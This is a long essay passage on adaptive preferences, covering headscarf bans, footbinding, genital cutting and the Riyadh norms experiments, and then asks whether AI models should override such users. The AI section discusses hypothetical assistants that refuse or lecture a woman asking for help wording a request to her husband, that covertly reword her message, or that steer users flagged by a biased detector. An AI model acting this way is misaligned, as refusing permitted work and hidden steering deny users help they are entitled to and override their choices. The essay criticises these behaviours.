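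In *Behind the Veil of Origin*, Montpetit (2026) re-examined the circular using two large surveys that asked people their religion, comparing women who turned 16 before and after it. Among women who called themselves Muslim, the high-school completion rate was about 61% before the circular and then fell by 11 points relative to other women. When he identified Muslims by their father's nationality instead, the effect was slightly positive and not statistically significant.

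| Study | Rule | Who counts as Muslim | Younger group | Main result for Muslim women, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelgadir and Fouka | 2004 law | Father born in the Maghreb or Middle East | Under 19 in 2004 | Share with no completed secondary education up 3.9 points |
| Maurin and Navarrete Hernandez | 1994 circular | Father a national of a country in the Maghreb, the Middle East or the rest of Africa | Under 15 in 1994 | High-school completion up 7.2 to 7.8 points |
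| Montpetit | 1994 circular | Calls herself Muslim | Turned 16 after 1994 | High-school completion down 11 points |

Montpetit concludes that earlier researchers reached the wrong answer because they misclassified people. Only 71% of the women in his sample whose fathers were African nationals were Muslim, and a quarter were atheists. He also found that Muslim women in the affected age groups were 12 points more likely to report discrimination at school, which supports Abdelgadir and Fouka's explanation.

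However, the surveys record women's religion in adulthood. Someone who grew up in a Muslim family, resented the pressure to veil and later gave up her faith would count as unaffected in Montpetit's analysis, though she is the sort of girl Maurin and Navarrete Hernandez have in mind. So the ban may have helped girls like her and harmed girls who remained Muslim. Montpetit also found that Muslim women in the affected age groups were, if anything, less likely to report religious conflict with their parents. He takes this as evidence that parents didn't react against the ban, but we would also expect it if the ban had eased tension at home.

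The fall of 11 points is also uncertain. Montpetit's data contain only a few religious groups. Allowing for this, he reports a p-value of 0.03 in his simplest analysis but 0.12 when he takes account of where the women lived at 15 and whether their parents worked. The French evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the ban helped or harmed Muslim girls overall, and it is too weak to justify overriding their choices for the sake of their education. Some evidence from Turkey supports the opposite policy. According to Montpetit, two studies found that more women took jobs there after the government lifted headscarf bans in the public sector.

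### Why adding options looks safe

If a woman chooses according to her own ranking, then

best of (old options and a new one) ≥ best of (old options)

because she can always go on doing what she did before. Suppose a refuge opens near Asha, who stays with a violent husband only because she has nowhere to go, and Meena, who has come to think that beatings don't matter. Asha moves in. Meena stays at home and is no worse off than before. She may also hear from Asha what it is like to live without being afraid, and a preference that deprivation has deformed might start to change.

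The official who opened the refuge didn't need to know which of the two women had an adaptive preference, and he didn't insult either of them. If he was wrong about what women in the town wanted, the refuge will have empty beds and he can spend the money on something else. A mistaken ban is harder to notice because the women it harms can't show what they would have chosen.

The argument works only if the old options stay as good as they were and the woman herself decides whether to take the new one, but neither condition always holds.

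### When a new option makes things worse

Suppose a man gives his wife 60 a week for the household, as custom requires. A factory opens and offers her a job at 50 a week. If he keeps paying, she can have 110. But he may decide that a woman who can earn doesn't need his money. If he does, she has to work all week to get 50, and she may get nothing if she turns the job down. The job offer has then led to the loss of her old option, 60 a week without the job, even though nobody banned it.

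Giving one person a new option can also remove another's protection, as Kandiyoti's older women found when their sons became free to choose their own wives. This is a reason to give the mothers a pension, but not a good reason to deny the sons that freedom.

Microcredit, small loans to people whom banks won't serve, was meant to give poor women more options. Khader argues that development organisations have been too quick to call this empowerment, because a woman may gain an income and still be at the mercy of her husband or of large companies. A loan can even leave her worse off if her husband spends the money and she has to repay it, and the lender's count of female borrowers would not show this.

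Layla, a borrower Kabeer and Khan interviewed in Kabul, was still too afraid of her husband to go out without his permission. Ingram describes borrowers who pretend to be subordinate to their husbands, and the pretence itself is an obstacle to their becoming free. The result from the Indian self-help groups Prillaman studied is more encouraging. But if social connections explain that result, a lender who wanted to reproduce it would have reason to keep the meetings even if it could send the money by phone.

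Khader holds that more income or more choices empower a woman only if they help her flourish. One of her examples is a woman whose husband becomes more violent because she earns more. Cudd objects that this standard makes the value of a woman's income depend on how violent men react to it. She thinks it would be better to raise the woman's income and reduce the violence. This seems right as a goal, but a lender who can't do anything about the violence still has to decide whether to lend to her. He could at least ask the woman, who probably has a better idea of what her husband will do.

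### Practices that one family can't give up alone

Sometimes the option people want doesn't exist until their neighbours want it too. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years. Starting when a girl was six to eight, they folded her toes under and forced her sole towards her heel, so that her foot grew to only about four inches. It was extremely painful, left women crippled and largely housebound, and may have killed one girl in ten.

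Mackie (1996) argues in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that foot-binding lasted because of the marriage market. Parents who hated it still did it, because a girl with natural feet couldn't make a proper marriage. As an invented example, suppose a good marriage gives a girl 10 units of benefit, binding does her 4 units of harm, and a girl with bound feet is sure to marry well. Binding her feet then leaves her with 10 − 4 = 6, while not binding them gives her 10x on average, where x is her chance of finding a family that will accept her. So leaving her feet alone is better for her only if x is above 0.6. If only one family in a hundred would accept her, x may be close to zero, and then even parents who care only about their daughter will bind her feet.

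On these figures, the practice could continue even if nobody had a deformed preference, though some of these parents probably had internalised the norm. Telling parents that they are free not to bind their daughters' feet doesn't help, because they still lack the option of having a daughter with natural feet who can marry.

Reformers created that option by asking parents to pledge that they wouldn't bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Within a group large enough for its members' children to marry one another, x rises to nearly 1, and a girl with natural feet gets about 10. Missionaries founded the first such society in 1874, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 grew to 300,000 members. Mackie cites figures from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, where the share of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero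 in 1919.

One part of the marriage explanation, that footbinding helped most girls marry into a higher class, is doubtful. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) examined 7,314 rural women and found that two-thirds did not marry into a higher class and 22% married into a lower one. But parents might still have bound their daughters' feet to keep them from falling further in class or remaining unmarried.

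Mackie predicted that pledges could also end female genital cutting in Africa. He later learned that villages in Senegal, starting with Malicounda, had come up with the same method without knowing of his article, and that it was spreading. But if cutting were a convention like the one in the example, nearly everyone in a community would do it or nearly no one would. In *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, Charles Efferson and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Sudanese state of Gezira. They noted which girls started the school year with henna on their feet, which Quartz's *We don’t really know what motivates families to circumcise their daughters* explains is a sign that a girl has been cut, rather than relying on interviews with parents. Cutting rates were neither very high nor very low, and families who cut their daughters lived next to families who didn't.

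Many parents in Gezira must therefore have had reasons of their own. The University of Zurich, in its account of the research, warns that a public declaration may only bring together families who were already inclined to stop. A pledge helps parents who are cutting their daughters because everyone else does, but it does much less for a mother who thinks her religion requires it.

A milder alternative can have the opposite problem of attracting too many people. In *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions*, Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2025) use a model to show that a less harmful practice may help a society give up a harmful one, or may become the new norm itself. The outcome depends on how heavily people penalise those who depart from the norm and on what people gain from the practice itself. In Somalia, a less severe form of female genital cutting known as "Sunna" has almost completely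 displaced the "Pharaonic" form, in which the wound is closed to leave only a small opening. Girls are better off than they would have been, but parents who can now choose something milder may feel less need to stop altogether.

### Telling people what their neighbours think

People may also stay with a practice because they overestimate how many others support it. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually have the final say on whether their wives work. The men attended in groups of 30 from the same area, and each knew roughly half of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their group had agreed.

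The researchers told a random half of the men the true number for their group. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up to a job-matching service. Among the men who weren't told the number, 23% chose the service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who were. The researchers telephoned the men three to five months later. In the informed group, about 16% of wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group, and about 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. The experiment was too small to show whether more wives in the informed group had found work.

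It is hard to say how much this did for the women's own choices, since their husbands signed them up and reported the results. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with about 300 women who had expressed interest in a one-day job making survey calls from home. A company offered them a choice between this job and a similar one interviewing people in shopping malls, which paid 20% more. It told some of them, chosen at random, that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Of the women who were told this, 33% chose the mall job and 26% turned up for it, compared with 18% and 15% of the others.

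Some of the uninformed women who chose to stay at home would have gone out if they had known what men thought, so their choice was constrained. An observer who saw only the uninformed women might have thought that more than four in five of them preferred to stay at home whatever anyone thought. The two-thirds who chose to stay at home after hearing the figure may have liked working at home, or had a husband in the other 18%, or believed that a woman belongs at home. The company didn't have to find out which reason applied, and it didn't tell any of the women that their preferences were deformed.

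Correcting beliefs works only where people privately reject the norm and don't know that others do too. In a country such as Guinea, where most women say that wife-beating is sometimes justified, accurately announcing how many say so could make things worse. Which norm people are asked about may also matter. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* found that students at King Saud University in Riyadh also underestimated support for women working, but the pattern was markedly different when the questions were about how a woman's job affects her family.

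### When she turns the better option down

Some people will refuse a better option even when it is available, they know about it and nobody would punish them for taking it. Nussbaum would leave most of these decisions to them, because her political goal is "capability, not actual functioning". A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A woman who fasts when she has plenty of food isn't well nourished, but she has the capability to be, so on Nussbaum's view the state has met its obligation to her.

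Looking only at the law makes it easy to overestimate what people can do. A legal right to inherit land gives a woman little real opportunity if, as in Kandiyoti's classic patriarchy, she would lose her brothers' support by claiming it. Officials should therefore find out what she would lose by claiming the land before they conclude that she has turned it down. They may need to offer her some other protection first.

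Nussbaum says that aiming at capability avoids the problem of paternalism only "to some extent". Her list of capabilities includes practical reason, the ability to reflect critically on one's own life, and she admits that many people don't reason in this way. Besides opening a refuge that Meena can choose to use, a government that follows Nussbaum has to make sure that Meena is able to question the idea that a good wife shouldn't mind beatings, for example by teaching girls about other ways of living. It can do this without telling her what to conclude, though someone who thinks obedience shouldn't be open to question will still see it as interference.

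Khader is more willing to try to change preferences, but wants outsiders to do it by deliberating with the people concerned. Her standard of basic flourishing is too vague for outsiders to apply on their own, so they have to work out with local women what flourishing requires there, what is preventing it and what to do about it. Suppose a charity notices that the women in a village eat last and are often ill. It thinks nobody should go hungry when there is enough food, so it plans a campaign to get families to eat together. The women might explain that they would rather feed the children first than eat with the men, and that some of them already hide food for their daughters. The charity would then see that its campaign wouldn't give the women what they wanted. Together they might settle on a midday meal for mothers and children at the school, which builds on what the women were already doing.

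In Andhra Pradesh, officials arrived with a conception of good health and the women came to share it. Khader's method, by contrast, lets women help set the aim as well as carry it out, which answers much of the complaint that a diagnosis discredits them. The women might also persuade a charity that it was wrong and that nothing needed to change.

But the charity has money and the women don't, so they may agree with whatever it seems to want. The women who speak for the village may be mothers-in-law who benefit from the existing rules, while the young wives say nothing. It would help to hold separate meetings and to promise the meals before asking what anyone thinks of the campaign. Deliberation may also fail to change someone's mind. If Meena has talked it over with people she trusts, knows that the refuge is open to her and still wants to stay, there may be nothing left to do except keep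 a bed free.

This restraint makes sense only if she is the one harmed by her choice. A mother who has her six-year-old's feet bound may pass Narayan's test, but, as with the ten-year-old bride, the state can override her to protect the girl. A ban still has to work, though. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish foot-binding in 1665 and failed despite severe penalties. The Nationalists banned it again in 1912, and this time it worked in many places. By then, reformers had spent almost forty years making it possible for a girl with natural feet to find a husband.

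## Should an AI system override a user whose preferences look adapted?

Engineers who build AI systems, like officials, have to decide how much weight to give a deprived person's wants. They often infer what people want from their choices or statements, then train the system to provide it. The attempt to make such systems act on human values or intentions is called AI alignment. If a woman asks for little because she has been offered little, a system perfectly aligned with her choices may keep offering her little.

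### Preferences as a target for AI

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compared six things designers could align a system with: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her objective interests, and moral values. He gave three reasons not to rely on revealed preferences: people want some things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and their preferences are adaptive. On the last point, he quoted Sen and warned that a system that responds to preferences alone could act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

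He also described a technical problem called degeneracy, where many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour optimal. The two rankings that would both lead a woman to stay with a violent husband are an example. Watching her for longer might not help, because revealed preferences are reliable only for choices people actually face.

Gabriel largely avoids the charge of disrespect because he is criticising a source of data. Like Begon, he treats what deprived people seem to want as poor evidence of what they deserve. He doesn't propose that a system tell a particular user her wants are adapted. But he says that people who have adapted "mistakenly believe" they are entitled to no more, and Baber would ask how he knows. He also suggests, as a rough limit, that AI shouldn't act against people's interests. A designer who took that to mean refusing any request that seemed bad for the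 user would be open to the charge of disrespect.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, rejected preferences as the target altogether. They call the approach they oppose "preferentist", a term they borrowed from Baber. One of their complaints is about how systems infer preferences. Many assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make random mistakes, so that

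probability of an option ∝ exp(β × its expected value to the person)

where a higher β means fewer mistakes.

An AI system can mistake a person's low expectations for a deformed preference. Staying is worth 40 to Asha, from the earlier example, and leaving only 10, because she thinks her family would probably turn her away. If β is 0.1, the odds that she stays are exp(0.1 × 30), or about 20 to 1. A system that observed many women like her would correctly infer that they value staying at 30 more than leaving. But if its designers had assumed that every woman who leaves gets a safe home, it would wrongly conclude that these women care very little about being safe.

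Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a general-purpose assistant with the norms of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake in those norms negotiate them. This looks more respectful, because a norm for a role can apply to everybody. A good pharmacist tells all her customers about side effects without needing to work out which of them have been deprived. But the result depends on who negotiates. If mothers-in-law speak for young wives, or developers speak for everyone, the norms may include the same expectations that made people worry about adaptation.

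### When may a system interfere?

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use Sen and Nussbaum's idea of capability to say when an AI system helps someone and when it wrongs her. They require that an interaction leave her able to live above a basic minimum. For each of the lives that were best by her own values before the interaction, she must also be able to live one at least as good by those values afterwards. A system may therefore remove options she doesn't care about, but not the ones her plans depend on.

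They illustrate justified paternalism with two friends talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown, but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto a downtown train, and the other pulls him off. London and Heidari think this is justified because four conditions hold:

1. The person who interferes knows what the other would choose, by his own goals and values, if he were informed and had thought about it.
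2. The other is ignorant of some fact that would lead him to choose it.
3. There is no way to tell him in time for him to choose for himself.
4. The interference doesn't burden him more than the mistake would.

An AI system could meet these conditions if it braked for a distracted driver, or if it blocked messages from a drunk user who had installed it for that purpose while sober. It would not meet them if a daughter used it to monitor her elderly father for his safety when he cared more about his privacy. London and Heidari expect justified cases to be rare, and say they aren't recommending that designers build paternalistic systems.

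The third condition rules out most interference by a conversational assistant, because the assistant can simply tell the user any fact it has that might change her mind. The conditions also use the person's own values to determine whether she is mistaken, so they don't imply that anyone else's judgement is better than hers.

But London and Heidari treat those values as fixed and leave cases where values change for later work. Meena has come to think that beatings don't matter, so on their account nobody could justify overriding her by appealing to what she values. A system could still benefit her by finding her a place in a refuge, because London and Heidari count real access to basic capabilities as a benefit even if she doesn't use it.

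### Is it ever right for a system to change what people want?

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, hold that AI systems are bound to influence what people want, so designers have to decide which influences are acceptable. They propose five limits. A system shouldn't set a person's immediate wants against her deeper commitments. It should lead to outcomes she would endorse looking back. It shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

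The limit on how much a system may change someone can be written

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ ≤ B

where each Δ is the distance, at one point in time, between the preferences she is expected to have with the system and those she would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention. B is the total the designers allow. Suppose that talking to an assistant raises the weight Meena gives to her own safety by 0.1, and that the change lasts. If the designers measure once a week, this adds 0.1 every week, and a budget of 1 is used up after ten weeks. A lasting change for the worse would use up the budget just as fast. The rule is a good protection against manipulation, but it also prevents a system from doing much for someone whose preferences deprivation has already damaged.

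Kanwal and Tran write that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where people's existing preferences "encode structural harm", and they give discrimination, addiction and violence as examples. They think intervention may be needed in such cases to preserve a person's agency.

Of the four proposals, this one is the most open to the charge of disrespect. It puts women who have lived with discrimination in the same group as addicts, and it includes no test for distinguishing people whose preferences reflect harm from those making the best of bad options. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that designers will need further moral commitments to say which changes are improvements. As in Andhra Pradesh, asking the woman afterwards won't settle this, because their test of endorsement uses preferences that the change has shaped.

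Micah Carroll and colleagues propose a much more cautious criterion, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences under consideration. Doing nothing always meets this criterion, so a system that followed it would probably often do nothing. For example, it couldn't encourage Meena to leave if leaving would make her any less comfortable, because by her present preferences she would gain nothing in return.

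The limit on false beliefs is easier to defend. Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual errors, not moral disagreements, and they advise caution when the evidence is poor. A system that followed it could tell Asha that her family would support her, but it couldn't treat Meena's view of marriage as an error to correct.

### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) made as many of its instructions as possible easy for users to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) said that it would not allow anyone to use its models for "undermining human autonomy".

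The company replaced these versions on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

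In the new version, OpenAI also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines her agency, "risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI doesn't want models to follow instructions only literally either. If a user is about to send an angry email that he might regret, the model can point this out and help him think it over. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

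OpenAI's rule is close to what Narayan and Khader ask of outsiders. Theories that appeal to informed preferences have the weakness that somebody else can claim to know what those preferences are. The rule avoids this because the user has to do the reflecting herself.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. Relying on character may work better in cases the rules don't cover, but it can make it harder for users to predict when a model will question their requests. Anthropic also warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document. Although published rules are good evidence of what a company intends, they are much weaker evidence of how its models treat a poor woman who asks for help.

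### Asking a husband's permission

Suppose Salma asks an AI assistant to help her word a message to her husband, asking his permission to take a job at a pharmacy. She doesn't explain why she needs it. She may be afraid of him, as Layla was in Kabul, or she may think that a good wife asks, as Farah did. Or "permission" may just be her word for the conversation any couple would have before one of them started working nights. Her request is consistent with all three, but it does show that whatever deprivation has done to her, it hasn't stopped her from wanting to work.

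The assistant could just write the message. If Salma's husband is like most of the young men in the Riyadh experiment, who privately thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, a well-worded message may be all she needs. Even if she has internalised the rule that wives must ask, the message could get her a job and an income of her own. But if she wrongly believes that the law requires his consent, or hasn't thought about what she would do if he said no, the message alone won't help with either problem.

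The assistant could also write the message and then mention other options once. It might offer to help her answer her husband's likely objections, or to check whether the law where she lives gives him any say. This help is useful to her whether she is frightened, dutiful or only being polite. The message should come first so that she doesn't have to read advice to get what she asked for. If she ignores the offer, the assistant should drop it, because repeating it would suggest that her first answer didn't count. Even a single mention carries some risk, since her husband may read her phone, but an offer to help with his objections is safer than a paragraph about leaving him.

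Refusing to help Salma, or telling her that she needs nobody's permission, is much worse. Even if she doesn't need permission by law, telling her so may not help her at home. She would still have to ask her husband, but without the assistant's help. The assistant would also be treating a fact about her marriage as a fault in her thinking, which Khader calls psychologizing the structural.

It would be worse still to steer her without telling her, for example by changing "would you be happy for me to take this job?" to "I have decided to take this job". She might send the message without noticing the difference, and she would have to face his reaction. Such steering also fails London and Heidari's conditions for justified paternalism, because the assistant doesn't know what she would choose if she were better informed, and it could tell her whatever it thinks she is missing.

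If Salma adds that her husband might beat her for asking, the assistant should respond to the danger. It can ask whether she is safe and tell her where she could get help. Like the official who opened the refuge, it doesn't need a view about her preferences to do this.

OpenAI's passage on second-guessing seems to support writing the message and mentioning other options once. It is less clear how the rest of the new Model Spec applies. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI added defaults on supporting human agency and on following relevant social norms. These two defaults may conflict if wives in Salma's town customarily ask permission. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once.

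A fair test is to compare how the assistant treats Salma with how it would treat a man who wants help asking his wife whether he can take a job abroad. If it would offer to help him prepare for her objections, it can make Salma the same offer. It is diagnosing selectively if it would write his message without comment but give Salma a talk about her rights.

### A detector for deformed preferences

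A developer might hope to avoid these errors by building a detector that picks out the users whose preferences really are deformed, so that the assistant could steer only them. Suppose 10,000 users make requests like Salma's, and 5% of them, or 500, have deformed preferences. The detector catches 80% of these users and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It then flags

0.8 × 500 = 400 users rightly

and

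0.1 × 9,500 = 950 users wrongly.

The detector flags 1,350 women, but only 400 of them, or about 30%, have deformed preferences. The other 950 are making ordinary choices, even though the detector correctly classifies about 90% of women making ordinary choices and 80% of women with deformed preferences. It also misses 100 women with deformed preferences.

The result depends heavily on how common deformed preferences are, as the table shows for the same detector.

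| Share of users with deformed preferences | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 700 | 77% |

Baber thinks deformed preferences are rare, and Khader thinks thorough internalisation may be rare too. If they are right, a developer should expect something like what the first two rows describe.

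Whether a wrong flag matters depends on what the assistant does next. Suppose steering a woman does her b units of good if the flag was right and h units of harm if it was wrong. With 5% of users affected, steering everyone who is flagged does more good than harm only if 400b > 950h, so b must be more than about 2.4 times h. Even then, 950 women would be harmed so that 400 others could benefit. Mentioning other options once burdens each woman very little, so the assistant can do it for all 10,000 without a detector. It would also reach the 100 affected women whom the detector missed.

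An average error rate can hide selective diagnosis too. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,500 women without deformed preferences live in a country where wives customarily ask permission. The detector might wrongly flag 40% of them, which is 800 women, and only 2% of the other 7,500, which is 150. The total is still 950, so the developer can report an error rate of 10%. But the assistant would be twenty times as likely to wrongly doubt a woman from that country as one from elsewhere. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, if the detector had learned to react to words such as "husband" and "permission".

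The detector's 80% catch rate would also be hard to establish. The developer would need to test it on women whose preferences were already known to be deformed, and no objective test can identify such women. If the developer pays people to label the requests that look adapted, the detector will learn to reproduce their diagnoses, including any mistakes they make about cultures they don't know.

There is very little direct evidence for this argument. Gabriel, London and Heidari, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and Kanwal and Tran offer arguments and formal models, but they don't measure how often assistants mistake a constrained choice for a deformed preference. The numbers in the detector example are invented. Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A researcher could send an assistant the same request many times, changing only the user's apparent sex, class, disability or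 country, and count how often it gave unrequested advice. It would be more important, but harder, to learn what happened to the women afterwards.

### The case against always deferring

A system that always gives people what they seem to want can also do harm. Suppose a job-search assistant learns from what its users click on. A woman who expects to be turned down for anything better clicks on sewing work she can do at home. The assistant shows her more of it, and after a month she no longer sees pharmacy jobs. She keeps clicking on sewing work, which seems to confirm that she prefers it. Sunstein made a similar point about governments that consult preferences their own laws have helped produce.

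The Riyadh experiment illustrates how wrong such inferences could be. Women there were more likely to choose the job in a shopping mall if they had heard how many young men supported women working. An assistant trained on the choices of women who hadn't heard this would have had good statistical grounds for hiding that job.

There is better evidence that automated systems can influence people on this scale. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. They also cite research that found that recommender systems made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied. Neither finding is specifically about deprived people, but both make it harder to regard a system that follows people's choices as neutral.

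This objection is strong against an assistant that infers what a woman wants and then narrows what she sees, but much weaker against one that does what she asks. Salma asked for a message, and the assistant wrote one that left her with at least as many options as before. The woman looking for work never asked anyone to hide the pharmacy jobs. The job-search assistant treated its guess about what she wanted as her decision, much as a paternalist would, except that it guessed she wanted less rather than more.

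A developer could correct this without diagnosing anybody. The assistant could keep showing all users some jobs unlike the ones they had clicked on, say what those jobs pay, and let users change or delete what it had inferred about them. If a user then keeps choosing to sew at home, the assistant should help her find the best-paid sewing work.
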